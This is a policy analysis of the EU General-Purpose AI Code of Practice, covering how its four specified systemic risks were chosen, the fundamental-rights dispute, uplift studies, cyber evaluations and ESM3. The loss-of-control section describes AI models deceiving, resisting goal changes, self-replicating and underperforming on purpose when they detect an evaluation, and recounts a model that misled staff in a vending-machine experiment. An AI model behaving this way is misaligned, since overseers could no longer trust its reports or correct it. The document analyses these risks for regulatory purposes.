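The March version, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), settled the four risks. It moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration" and changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because readers had found the original label clearer. Providers had to set systemic risk tiers, the measurable levels that help decide whether a risk is acceptable, for the four selected risks, but the tiers became optional for any others.

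The March draft called the four risks "selected", and the final text in July calls them "specified". The risks did not change, and the new word seems to remove an ambiguity. In the draft, "select" described both what the drafters had done and what a signatory had to do with further risks. The final text specifies four risks and leaves the signatory to identify the rest.

In a box in the December draft of the Code, the AI Office called systemic risk "a fundamental notion" that must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign. It suggested that the list and some of the criteria "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. This was a good point, but the final text keeps the list in an appendix to the Code, which is voluntary. A company that has not signed must still assess systemic risks under Article 55, but it has not agreed that these four are among them.

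### From describing a risk to testing whether it is systemic

In November the drafters described the "nature" of a risk along eight dimensions: its origin, who drives it, whether anyone intends it, how novel it is, the ratio of its probability to its severity, its speed, its visibility while it unfolds, and the course of events. Where a risk fell on these dimensions did not make it more or less systemic, whether it was sudden or gradual, open or hidden, unlikely and catastrophic or likely and mild.

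In December the drafters replaced the dimensions with considerations that count in favour of calling a risk systemic. Speed became "high velocity", and the course of events became "compounding or cascading". They added irreversibility and asymmetric impact, meaning that a few actors or events can do great damage. Intent, novelty, visibility and the ratio of probability to severity disappeared from the list. The drafters also added three considerations taken from the wording of Article 3(65) and three practical ones:

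- whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk
- whether a model provider, as opposed to the maker of a product built on the model, can meaningfully assess it
- whether existing work has shown that aspects of it can be assessed

In March, the drafters removed the practical considerations because they might change or depend on the circumstances of individual signatories. That left a single list of six features: being specific to advanced capabilities, having significant impact, and the four from December that describe how harm unfolds. It was unclear from the list whether a risk needed all six.

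The final text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, divides the features into three essential characteristics, which restate Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. The essential three include a requirement missing from both earlier lists, that the impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The contributing six are the four older features plus two new ones, that the risk grows with the model's capabilities and that it grows with the model's reach. This division is an improvement because a slow or reversible harm can still qualify, whereas in March a provider could have read high velocity as a condition on a par with significant impact.

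Some of what the drafters dropped between November and July was useful. Suppose a widely used model makes hiring tools slightly worse for women. This harm is likely, modest for each person, gradual and hard to see. In November a provider could have recorded each of those facts. The July list has an entry for fast harm but none for gradual or hidden harm, and those two features make biased hiring hard to correct. Bias would still score on reach, and perhaps on asymmetric impact, since a single model can affect thousands of employers. Losing the ratio of probability to severity matters less, because the Act's own definition of risk combines the two.

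### The reasons for choosing these four

The chairs explained the March cuts in notes next to the list. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They wrote that some risks they had considered earlier were serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or other laws. They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the business conduct of the largest online platforms.

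The final Code gives a shorter explanation. It derives the four risks from the types, nature and sources of systemic risk, "taking into account international approaches pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110". Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to take such approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes.

The international argument strongly supports including the four listed risks but is a poor reason for leaving out discrimination. Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a drafter who relied on the recital alone would have kept discrimination.

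The December draft makes the removal of discrimination from the list harder to explain. The drafters had checked that draft's list against four international documents: the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD paper on future AI risks. They wrote that they had used this check and all their other considerations to identify the selected risks, which included discrimination. They had also already applied the test of being specific to high-impact capabilities. Neither the Act nor the main test changed between December and March, but the drafters changed their minds about whether discrimination met the test. Their published note does not explain why, though its reference to other laws may be the real reason.

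### The dispute over fundamental rights

Rights groups were unhappy with the list even while it included discrimination. In December 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, complained that the first draft neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Unlike the complaint that followed in March, this one was about the balance of the whole list, so keeping discrimination would not have satisfied CDT.

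After the March draft, criticism became more specific and came from more groups. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 explicitly names discrimination and harm to privacy, yet neither was among the selected risks. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act that requires a causal link between high-impact capabilities and the risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, said the draft downgraded rights to "optional". A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that the *International Scientific Report* recognises risks to fundamental rights, so the drafters were departing from the international consensus they claimed to follow.

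The negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* carried more political weight. Its signatories included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the final talks. The others came from four political groups, from the centre-right to the Greens. They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary", and argued that a code of practice could not narrow a text the legislators had agreed.

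Not all companies wanted the shorter list. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, repeated concerns it had raised over the first draft about which risks were selected. It wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate risks without having to predict the state of the technology years ahead. Commercial pressure probably still played a part. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes a workshop on the draft where one participant, unnamed under the meeting's rules, spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

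The chairs were the main defenders of the four, and their case rests on the two reasons in the March notes.

#### Was assessment of rights risks really voluntary?

The negotiators overstated this. The March draft required a provider to "additionally select" any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee its model posing, provided the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the critics had good reason to be suspicious, because the chairs' note to the same draft described the other risks as ones "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A company that read both passages could easily have decided to do nothing about those risks.

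Article 55(1) of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not a code lists them, and the preamble to the March draft confirmed that gaps in the Code do not remove this duty. The list therefore determines who judges whether a risk is systemic. The Code classifies help with biological weapons as a systemic risk, but each provider decides for itself whether discrimination is one, and most have a financial interest in deciding that it is not.

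#### Is discrimination specific to the most advanced models?

The Act's wording supports the chairs' principle, though it supports their result less clearly. The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the criteria for classifying a model, which concern capabilities, with the risks its provider must then assess, which include any large harm to health, safety, rights or society. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities in the definition itself, so a harm is not systemic just because it affects a fundamental right. The negotiators' letter quotes the later words of that definition, about public health and fundamental rights, but omits the opening words about capabilities.

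The negotiators' argument is stronger if it starts from Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model because its *impact* is equivalent to that of frontier models, even if its capabilities are not. If every systemic risk has to be specific to frontier capabilities, the provider of such a model might have nothing to assess, which would make the designation pointless. The chairs could answer that Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities of general-purpose models as a class, so a risk can be systemic even when the model itself is not at the frontier. That reading would preserve the designation power but weaken the link to the frontier that the chairs rely on.

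Accepting the tie does not rule out discrimination as a systemic risk. On the reading that compares levels of risk, discrimination counts if the most advanced models make it markedly worse, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mixed evidence would justify asking each provider to examine the question, but it does not justify the chairs' confidence in moving discrimination off the list, or the November draft's declaration that it was systemic for every model.

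#### Does other EU law cover it?

This is the weaker of the chairs' reasons, at least as an interpretation of the Act. Nothing in Article 3(65) or 55(1) exempts a risk because another law deals with it. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are also crimes, and nobody suggests leaving them to the criminal law. The legislators did think about overlap, but the presumption in recital 118 helps only very large platforms. They could have written a general exemption for harms that other laws address, and they didn't.

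The argument is stronger as a practical one. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the data, the instructions and the decisions of the employer who uses it, and the model's developer may know none of these. The drafters allowed for this in December by accepting that a model provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. In its *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation replied that risks to rights arise in the model as well as in the finished system. The drafters had said much the same in December, when they warned that a model could transfer discriminatory patterns to many products. If one developer can correct a fault in the model, it makes little sense to leave the problem entirely to thousands of customers.

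The argument has also become weaker, because some of the protection that was supposed to make a model-level duty unnecessary is missing for now. The chairs relied partly on the Act's rules for AI systems, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed many of those rules. Data protection law still applies, and so does the Digital Services Act where a large platform is involved.

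The 5Rights letter also responded to a third reason for the shorter list, that it would make compliance easy because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The letter found that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully, and noted that Google's and Meta's omitted bias and discrimination. Existing frameworks are a reasonable guide to what companies can do at once, but a poor guide to what the Act requires, since companies wrote them voluntarily and chose which subjects to cover.

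#### What the critics gained by July

The chairs kept the four risks but strengthened the rest of the appendix. The five interests in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights, became the headings under which every signatory must look for risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) puts the search for further risks and the four specified risks in the same obligation. The drafters removed the phrase "for potential consideration", and signatories "will" now draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, and mentioned democratic processes and fundamental rights in the entry on manipulation.

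These changes partly address the complaint that rights had become optional, because signatories must now consider discrimination. A signatory can still answer that its model's biases are no worse than those of older models, and stop there if the evidence supports it. The negotiators wanted to rule out that answer, which was probably asking for too much given the wording of Article 3(65). They had a stronger case for putting discrimination back on the list in the narrower form of December 2024, which would have required every signatory to produce the evidence.

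## The four risks every signatory must assess

Every signatory must treat the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 of the Code as systemic, but it decides for itself whether any other risk, such as discrimination, is systemic. Measure 2.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, adds the four to the risks the signatory identifies itself. A company that thinks its model is useless for making chemical weapons still has to write scenarios of how the model could contribute to an attack, run evaluations, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

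A signatory must also set measurable systemic risk tiers for each of the four risks, and at least one tier must be a level of capability that the model has not reached yet. For other risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it cannot do so for these four. A signatory that sets tiers must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

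A signatory must assess each listed risk, but it can conclude that its model adds almost nothing to the danger. If the danger is small, the Code's principle of proportionality lets it keep the assessment short. CSET notes that providers choose the level of risk they find acceptable, although they must choose it in advance. But by signing, a provider agrees to treat the listed risks as systemic. It can no longer argue, for example, that a radiological attack on one city is not a systemic risk because it would not spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition in Article 3(65) matters only where the wording of a listed risk is unclear.

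### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm

This entry covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) "attacks or accidents". It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from a weapon's design to its use.

A person who wants to do damage but lacks some of the skill can use a model to help choose a method, find materials and work out why something failed. Because the entry mentions accidents, it also seems to cover someone who means no harm but uses a model to attempt work they cannot do safely.

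Two of the three parts of the definition in Article 3(65), market impact and propagation, are fairly easy to satisfy here. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because textbooks, search engines and older models already provide a little of the same help.

Researchers deal with this by measuring uplift, the ability a model adds beyond what people could manage with existing tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines it as the marginal gain in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out such an attack, compared with public tools alone. An experiment based on this definition follows the level reading of "specific", because it has to show only that the new model gives a lot more help than a weaker one, not that the weaker one gives none.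 The Code lists "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluation methods, but its glossary doesn't define the term.

#### What the biology studies found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. Without human guidance, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

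Only four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), but the model group got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a statistical analysis added afterwards, the team estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be nothing or more than a doubling.

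*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the result proves hands-on skill is the real barrier, as some readers concluded. It re-examines the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for one step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right DNA fragments from a set. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, and models frequently gave wrong advice at this step. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is probably a poor guide to what novices could do now.

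On computer-based tasks, models of about the same age already made a large difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. One weakness is that just ten people, alternating between the two conditions, did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

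The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reconciles the two results in the obvious way, by suggesting that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This leaves open which barrier a model must lower for the Code's entry to apply. The entry covers design as well as use, so a large gain in digital analysis should count. A provider could reply that a model does not "significantly" lower the barriers to a weapon if the next barrier still stops almost everyone. That argument was fairly strong in 2025, but it gets weaker as models get better at correcting people's laboratory mistakes.

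Gupta and colleagues tested plans for attacks across all four CBRN fields. They recruited 527 people with at most some relevant coursework, gave some of them a search engine and others a pre-release model, and had experts grade the plans without knowing which tool had been used. They counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revisions of existing ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, the experts rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level instruction, but the model gave no material uplift. A model can give expert answers without adding much to what a motivated person finds online. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and the retested model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

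#### The choice of baseline

All three of these studies compared models with the internet. The company Reflection instead compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3. The sample was small, one outlier affected the result, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. Comparing two models cannot establish that without either a group that uses no model or an absolute standard, such as the trial's own checklist of 14 things a workable protocol should contain.

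The Code's entry on CBRN risks does not specify a baseline for measuring uplift, and the choice matters a great deal. Uplift can stay close to zero while the absolute danger grows, whether it is measured against the best free model or a company's own previous model. A free model is the fairer baseline for the narrow question of what one more release adds, but an assessment that uses only that baseline would miss the danger the companies have created together.

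The studies also concentrate on novices, although the entry refers to "malicious actors" of any skill. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and check the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). For such users, the relevant words in the entry are "increasing the potential impact", and a provider can learn very little about that from a study of novices.

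### Cyber offence

The cyber entry covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. It repeats the CBRN entry's wording about lower barriers and greater impact. Its examples are finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them, using that code in operations and scaling up attacks.

The path from capability to harm is shorter for cyber attacks than for biological ones because the whole attack can happen on computers. An operator can give a model a target and leave it to work without learning how to carry out the attack, which removes most of the barrier. Evaluators therefore often test what a model can do alone and infer from the results how much it would help an attacker.

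The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests. In April 2026 it evaluated a model from Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In later testing, the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

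These simulations are easier than real targets because the evaluators gave the model network access at the start, no defenders responded to it, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once it was inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

For the Code, the trend across models may matter more than any single score. AISI compared seven models on the same network with the same computing budget and found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. Spending ten times as much on computing improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator, so attackers may be limited more by money than by skill.

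This also links the risk to high-impact capabilities, because older models made very little progress on the same attack. Such an attack would clearly affect the market too, especially if the victims were banks, ports or power companies. The risk fits the propagation requirement well on either reading, since the model's abilities pass into the products built on it and an attack on widely used software can spread from firm to firm.

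The baseline problem also arises here. The UK institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 completed the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, as reported in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot, its developer, later released the weights, so a company with a new closed model can now argue that attackers already have this ability for free. But that argument shouldn't be convincing yet, because one success in ten is far below six in ten, and an attack's scalability depends in large part on its reliability.

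### Harmful manipulation

The entry on manipulation covers "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", so misleading a single minister or central banker would qualify. The entry also includes "significantly enhancing capabilities" for this kind of influence, particularly in long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect it.

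A campaign might use a model to hold thousands of separate conversations, each adjusted to the person's fears and opinions, or one long conversation with an official. The drafters presumably stressed long exchanges and hidden influence because simple models can write propaganda, and a better model would plausibly have an advantage in those two areas. If an advanced model only produced the same propaganda faster, it would be harder to call the risk specific to frontier models.

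Market impact is the hardest part of Article 3(65) for harmful manipulation to meet. A distorted election harms society and fundamental rights, but it has "a significant impact on the Union market" only if that phrase is read broadly. A campaign to cause a bank run would meet even a narrow reading. The propagation requirement is easier to meet, because a persuasive model is just as persuasive in the products other firms build on it. Signatories don't have to settle these questions, but a provider that has not signed could still raise them.

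Uplift in harmful manipulation can be measured in principle, and Hong and colleagues mention that others have run randomised trials on political persuasion. But the result depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The same chatbot might look powerful next to a leaflet, ordinary next to a good human campaigner, and no better than last year's chatbot. Trials also usually measure changes in opinion, which honest argument can cause too, whereas the Code's entry concerns distortion. A provider that measures only persuasion would have to explain which part of the effect is harmful.

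### Loss of control

Loss of control covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can happen without a malicious actor. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

Appendix 1.3 of the Code separates a model's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its situation allows). A plausible loss-of-control disaster needs all three. The model would have to be good at long-term planning and at evading oversight, pursue something its developers did not intend, and have access to important systems with few people watching. In the other three risks, a human attacker usually supplies the bad intention, so the danger depends mostly on the model's capabilities.

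Uplift does not fit loss of control, because nobody gains an ability. The level reading still works if one compares how likely people are to lose control of an advanced model and of a weaker one. By that comparison, loss of control is probably the most specific to frontier models of the four risks, since a weak model cannot evade competent supervision for long. The European Commission also names it as a systemic risk when introducing its guidelines, which helps in applying the definition to providers that have not signed the Code. The market impact could be very large if the model ran important services. Propagation is still hard to establish for a model that its developer uses only internally.

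The evidence is also harder to trust because a model may detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which the Code's glossary includes in its definition of deception. A poor score on a hacking test might therefore come from a weak model or from one that is hiding its ability. Signatories must use methods that minimise this kind of deception, but they cannot be sure the methods have worked.

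Read literally, the loss-of-control entry would cover trivial events. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. The model sold metal cubes below cost, misled staff and tried to contact the security team after someone told it that it was a computer program. A similar system at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Nobody could reliably direct these models, but the losses were far too small to be systemic. The paper also argues that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems built to work largely without people. The loss-of-control entry has the same problem, because the owners of an autonomous agent have given up some control on purpose. The signatory therefore has to decide how much further loss of control counts as a systemic risk.

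### How the four entries describe severity

| Risk | Increase named in the entry | Scale or target named in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Lower barriers or greater potential impact | None |
| Cyber offence | Lower barriers or greater potential impact | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Greater capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
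| Loss of control | None | None |

The increases in the middle column must be significant, but the Code does not say how large that is, and "significant" describes the increase, not the harm. A model that tripled the chance of an attack from one in a billion to three in a billion would increase it by a large factor, but the chance would still be tiny. A company therefore cannot judge how bad a risk is from uplift alone, and because the CBRN entry sets no minimum scale, it needs another measure of severity. Gupta and colleagues chose scenarios aimed at causing 100 or more casualties or, for the nuclear ones, at acquiring and transferring nuclear material. That is sensible for a study, but another company could choose 10 or 10,000 casualties and follow the entry just as faithfully.

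The cyber entry appears to cover only attacks that are both "large-scale" and "sophisticated". Read strictly, it leaves out a crude phishing campaign that reaches millions and a sophisticated attack on one small firm. The phishing campaign could do more damage than many sophisticated attacks, so the strict reading seems wrong, and a signatory reading the appendix in good faith should not rely on it. The targets in the manipulation entry are better chosen because they include both large groups and a few important people.

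The three entries that mention a significant increase cover the risk even without one. Each starts with a broad statement of the risk and continues with "This includes". Under the glossary, whatever follows "includes" is a minimum, not a complete list. A company that finds no significant increase therefore still has to keep the risk in its assessment and argue that the risk is acceptable.

Of the four risks, loss of control depends most on the definition in Article 3(65), because its entry in the Code doesn't specify how much a model must increase the risk or how large the harm must be. The article's requirement of a "significant impact" separates a minor loss of control, such as one involving a vending machine, from a catastrophe, but it is no more precise than the entry. The drafters may have thought that any real loss of control over an advanced model would be serious enough. This is plausible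 for a model that copies itself to outside servers, but much less so for one that ignores an instruction.

### ESM3 and the models outside the list

A risk creates no duty if the model is not general-purpose, even if the risk fits an entry perfectly. ESM3, for example, is a protein-design model that takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and predicts the rest. Anyone can download its smallest version, but its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger ones only through an interface with safety filters.

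Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from intention to release. They judged from the model's documentation, without an uplift trial, that it could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that other researchers consider such tools unlikely to add much real danger. But if Qureshi and colleagues are right, ESM3 poses the kind of risk that the CBRN entry describes.

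The obstacle is the Commission's test for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times that figure, but the model works with proteins and produces no human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

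The Act gives Qureshi and colleagues some support. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input to consider when designating models. But Article 3(63) requires a "wide range of distinct tasks", and predicting, completing and designing proteins are fairly similar tasks. The Commission's reading seems more natural, though the FAQ allows exceptions in both directions.

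They suggest that the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, or drop the language requirement from its guidelines. The legislators could also let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. This last option would be slow, but it would address the cause, since the others stretch a definition meant for something else. It might also cover many small developers. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 AI models in biology and calls 72 of them notable, so the rule would need a good test of which ones are dangerous.

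The Code covers these tools indirectly. Signatories must consider other software that people may foreseeably combine with their models, and must evaluate each model with the tools it is likely to have in use. If a chatbot could operate ESM3 for someone who does not understand protein design, the chatbot's provider should test that combination as part of its CBRN assessment. EvolutionaryScale would have no such duty for the protein model itself, and someone trained to use ESM3 directly would not need the chatbot.

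## How a provider identifies further systemic risks

The Code treats four specified risks as systemic, but a signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its own model poses. Under Measure 2.1, the signatory compiles a list of candidates, analyses the nature and sources of each one, and then decides which are systemic. Each risk that qualifies needs its own scenarios, evaluations and estimate of probability and severity, much like the specified four. The signatory drops the other candidates from the assessment.

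### Compiling the candidates

A candidate is any risk that "could stem from the model and be systemic", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. A possibility is enough at this stage, so a careful signatory will list some risks that it expects to reject. It starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which correspond to the five protected interests in Article 3(65). These types can overlap. For example, an attack on a hospital's computers could count as a risk to both public health and public security. The overlap doesn't matter, because the types only help the signatory think of candidates.

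The drafters added examples that signatories "will draw upon". Besides discrimination and privacy, which were at the centre of the dispute over the list of four, they include major accidents, public mental health, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. They also include "non-human welfare", which the drafters did not define but presumably meant to cover animals. Signatories can draw upon an example without including it, so the provider of a model that only writes text could leave out fake photographs with a sentence of explanation, but the provider of an image model could not.

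The signatory must take three kinds of information into account:

- information that does not depend on its own model, which it can gather from research literature, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or with people the model may affect
- information about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses
- relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel or other bodies that the Office has endorsed for this purpose

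Under the Code's glossary, a competitor's model counts as a "similar model" if the signatory assumes, based on what it knows, that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are materially similar to those of its own. A company therefore cannot ignore an accident just because it involved a competitor's model.

The AI Office's place on this list lets it influence signatories without amending the Code. If it published a warning about a kind of harm, every signatory would have to consider the warning when compiling candidate risks, though each would still decide for itself whether the harm was systemic.

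A signatory must go through the whole procedure at least once before it places a model on the market. It must do so again when something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, for example if it builds the model into a very different product or if a similar model contributes to a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the procedure at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can keep the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold.

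### The essential characteristics and Article 3(65)

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of the nature of a risk: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and "said impact" can spread at scale across the value chain. Each cites Article 3(65), but together they do not reproduce it exactly.

The Code leaves out the Act's clause on what causes the market impact, which can be the models' reach or harm to one of the five interests. A signatory considers the interests earlier, when it compiles its list of risks. Reach is now one of the contributing characteristics, and the number of users is also among the sources of risk. As a result, harm that comes purely from reach has no type of its own. If thousands of firms lost money because the same model failed, the signatory would have to think to classify this under "society as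 a whole", where the nearest example is economic security. The change probably excludes nothing, but it makes such harm easier to overlook.

The drafters also chose one possible reading of the words about propagation by applying them to the impact. A signatory that follows the Code literally must therefore ask how far the damage spreads through the firms that build on its model, as well as whether the dangerous ability spreads.

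The Code's glossary gives the definitions in Article 3 of the Act precedence over any competing meaning in the Code, so a signatory cannot use the Code's wording to reject a risk that meets Article 3(65). This resolves conflicts over reach, where Article 3(65) is clear, but not over propagation, because there is no agreed reading of the article on that point.

A risk appears to need all three essential characteristics to count as systemic, because the appendix calls them "essential" and Article 3(65) makes all of them necessary. The appendix also states that all the characteristics, including these three, "inform" the identification of systemic risks, which on its own might suggest that a risk could lack one of the three and still count.

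### The contributing characteristics

Six further features help a signatory judge whether a risk is systemic:

- **Capability-dependent.** The risk grows as models become more capable, or only appears at the frontier. Automated hacking is a clear case.
- **Reach-dependent.** The risk grows with the model's reach, as when more and more employers screen applicants with the same biased model.
- **High velocity.** The harm can happen quickly, possibly faster than anyone can respond.
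- **Compounding or cascading.** The harm can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction. A power cut that stops hospitals and payment systems is an example.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse.** The harm causes lasting changes that take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair, or that nobody can repair. People cannot make leaked medical records secret again.
- **Asymmetric impact.** A few people or events can cause damage out of all proportion to their number, as one small group with a pathogen could.

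The Code makes scale part of the essential test for systemic risk, through the words "significant" and "at scale", but treats speed and irreversibility only as contributing features. A harm can therefore be systemic even if it is slow and reversible, and a sudden, permanent harm to a handful of people probably does not qualify.

The six contributing features have no weights, and a risk does not need a minimum number of them. A risk with all three essential characteristics already meets the core of Article 3(65), so lacking speed or asymmetry cannot disqualify it. A risk that lacks an essential characteristic does not qualify even if it has all six contributing features. The contributing features therefore matter only as evidence when the signatory is unsure about an essential characteristic. A risk that grows steeply with capability is more likely to be specific to the frontier. Reach and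 cascades affect how far the impact spreads. Speed, irreversibility and asymmetry make the impact more likely to be significant, because people have less chance to limit or repair the damage.

The Code does not make these features inputs to the signatory's estimate of how severe the harm would be, even though permanent damage is worse than temporary damage. The signatory must take into account the information it gathered during identification, so its findings on reversibility should affect the estimate indirectly, but the Code has no rule that irreversible harm counts for more.

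Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and arrived at a somewhat different list. Its four dimensions are the scale and scope of the harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, possible irreversibility, and complexity, which lets damage cascade in ways that are hard to predict. Unlike the Code's list, theirs omits speed and asymmetry. The Code has close equivalents for three of the four dimensions, but it covers collective harm only in the broad heading "society as a whole". If many women stopped posting pictures of themselves or standing for office because strangers might make sexual images of them, the loss to public life would be more than the sum of the injuries to the women in the images. None of the Code's six features would prompt a signatory to look for such an effect.

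### Sources of risk

Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances that could produce the harm, and signatories may add more. Some of the capabilities are plainly dangerous, such as offensive hacking, while others are ordinary features, such as handling images as well as text. The propensities include discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The circumstances include how the provider releases the model, how many users it has, how easily someone could remove its guardrails, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

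These lists help a signatory work out how its own model could cause harm. For AI agents, the European Commission refers providers in its FAQ to the entries on autonomy, long-term planning, access to tools, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. A company that gives its model a web browser and lets it work unsupervised for hours would ask what could go wrong because of each of these.

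Many of the sources of systemic risk have little to do with whether a model is among the most capable. For example, a weak model can have a hundred million users and poor guardrails. A signatory may therefore find several sources behind a harm and still conclude that it is not a systemic risk, because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

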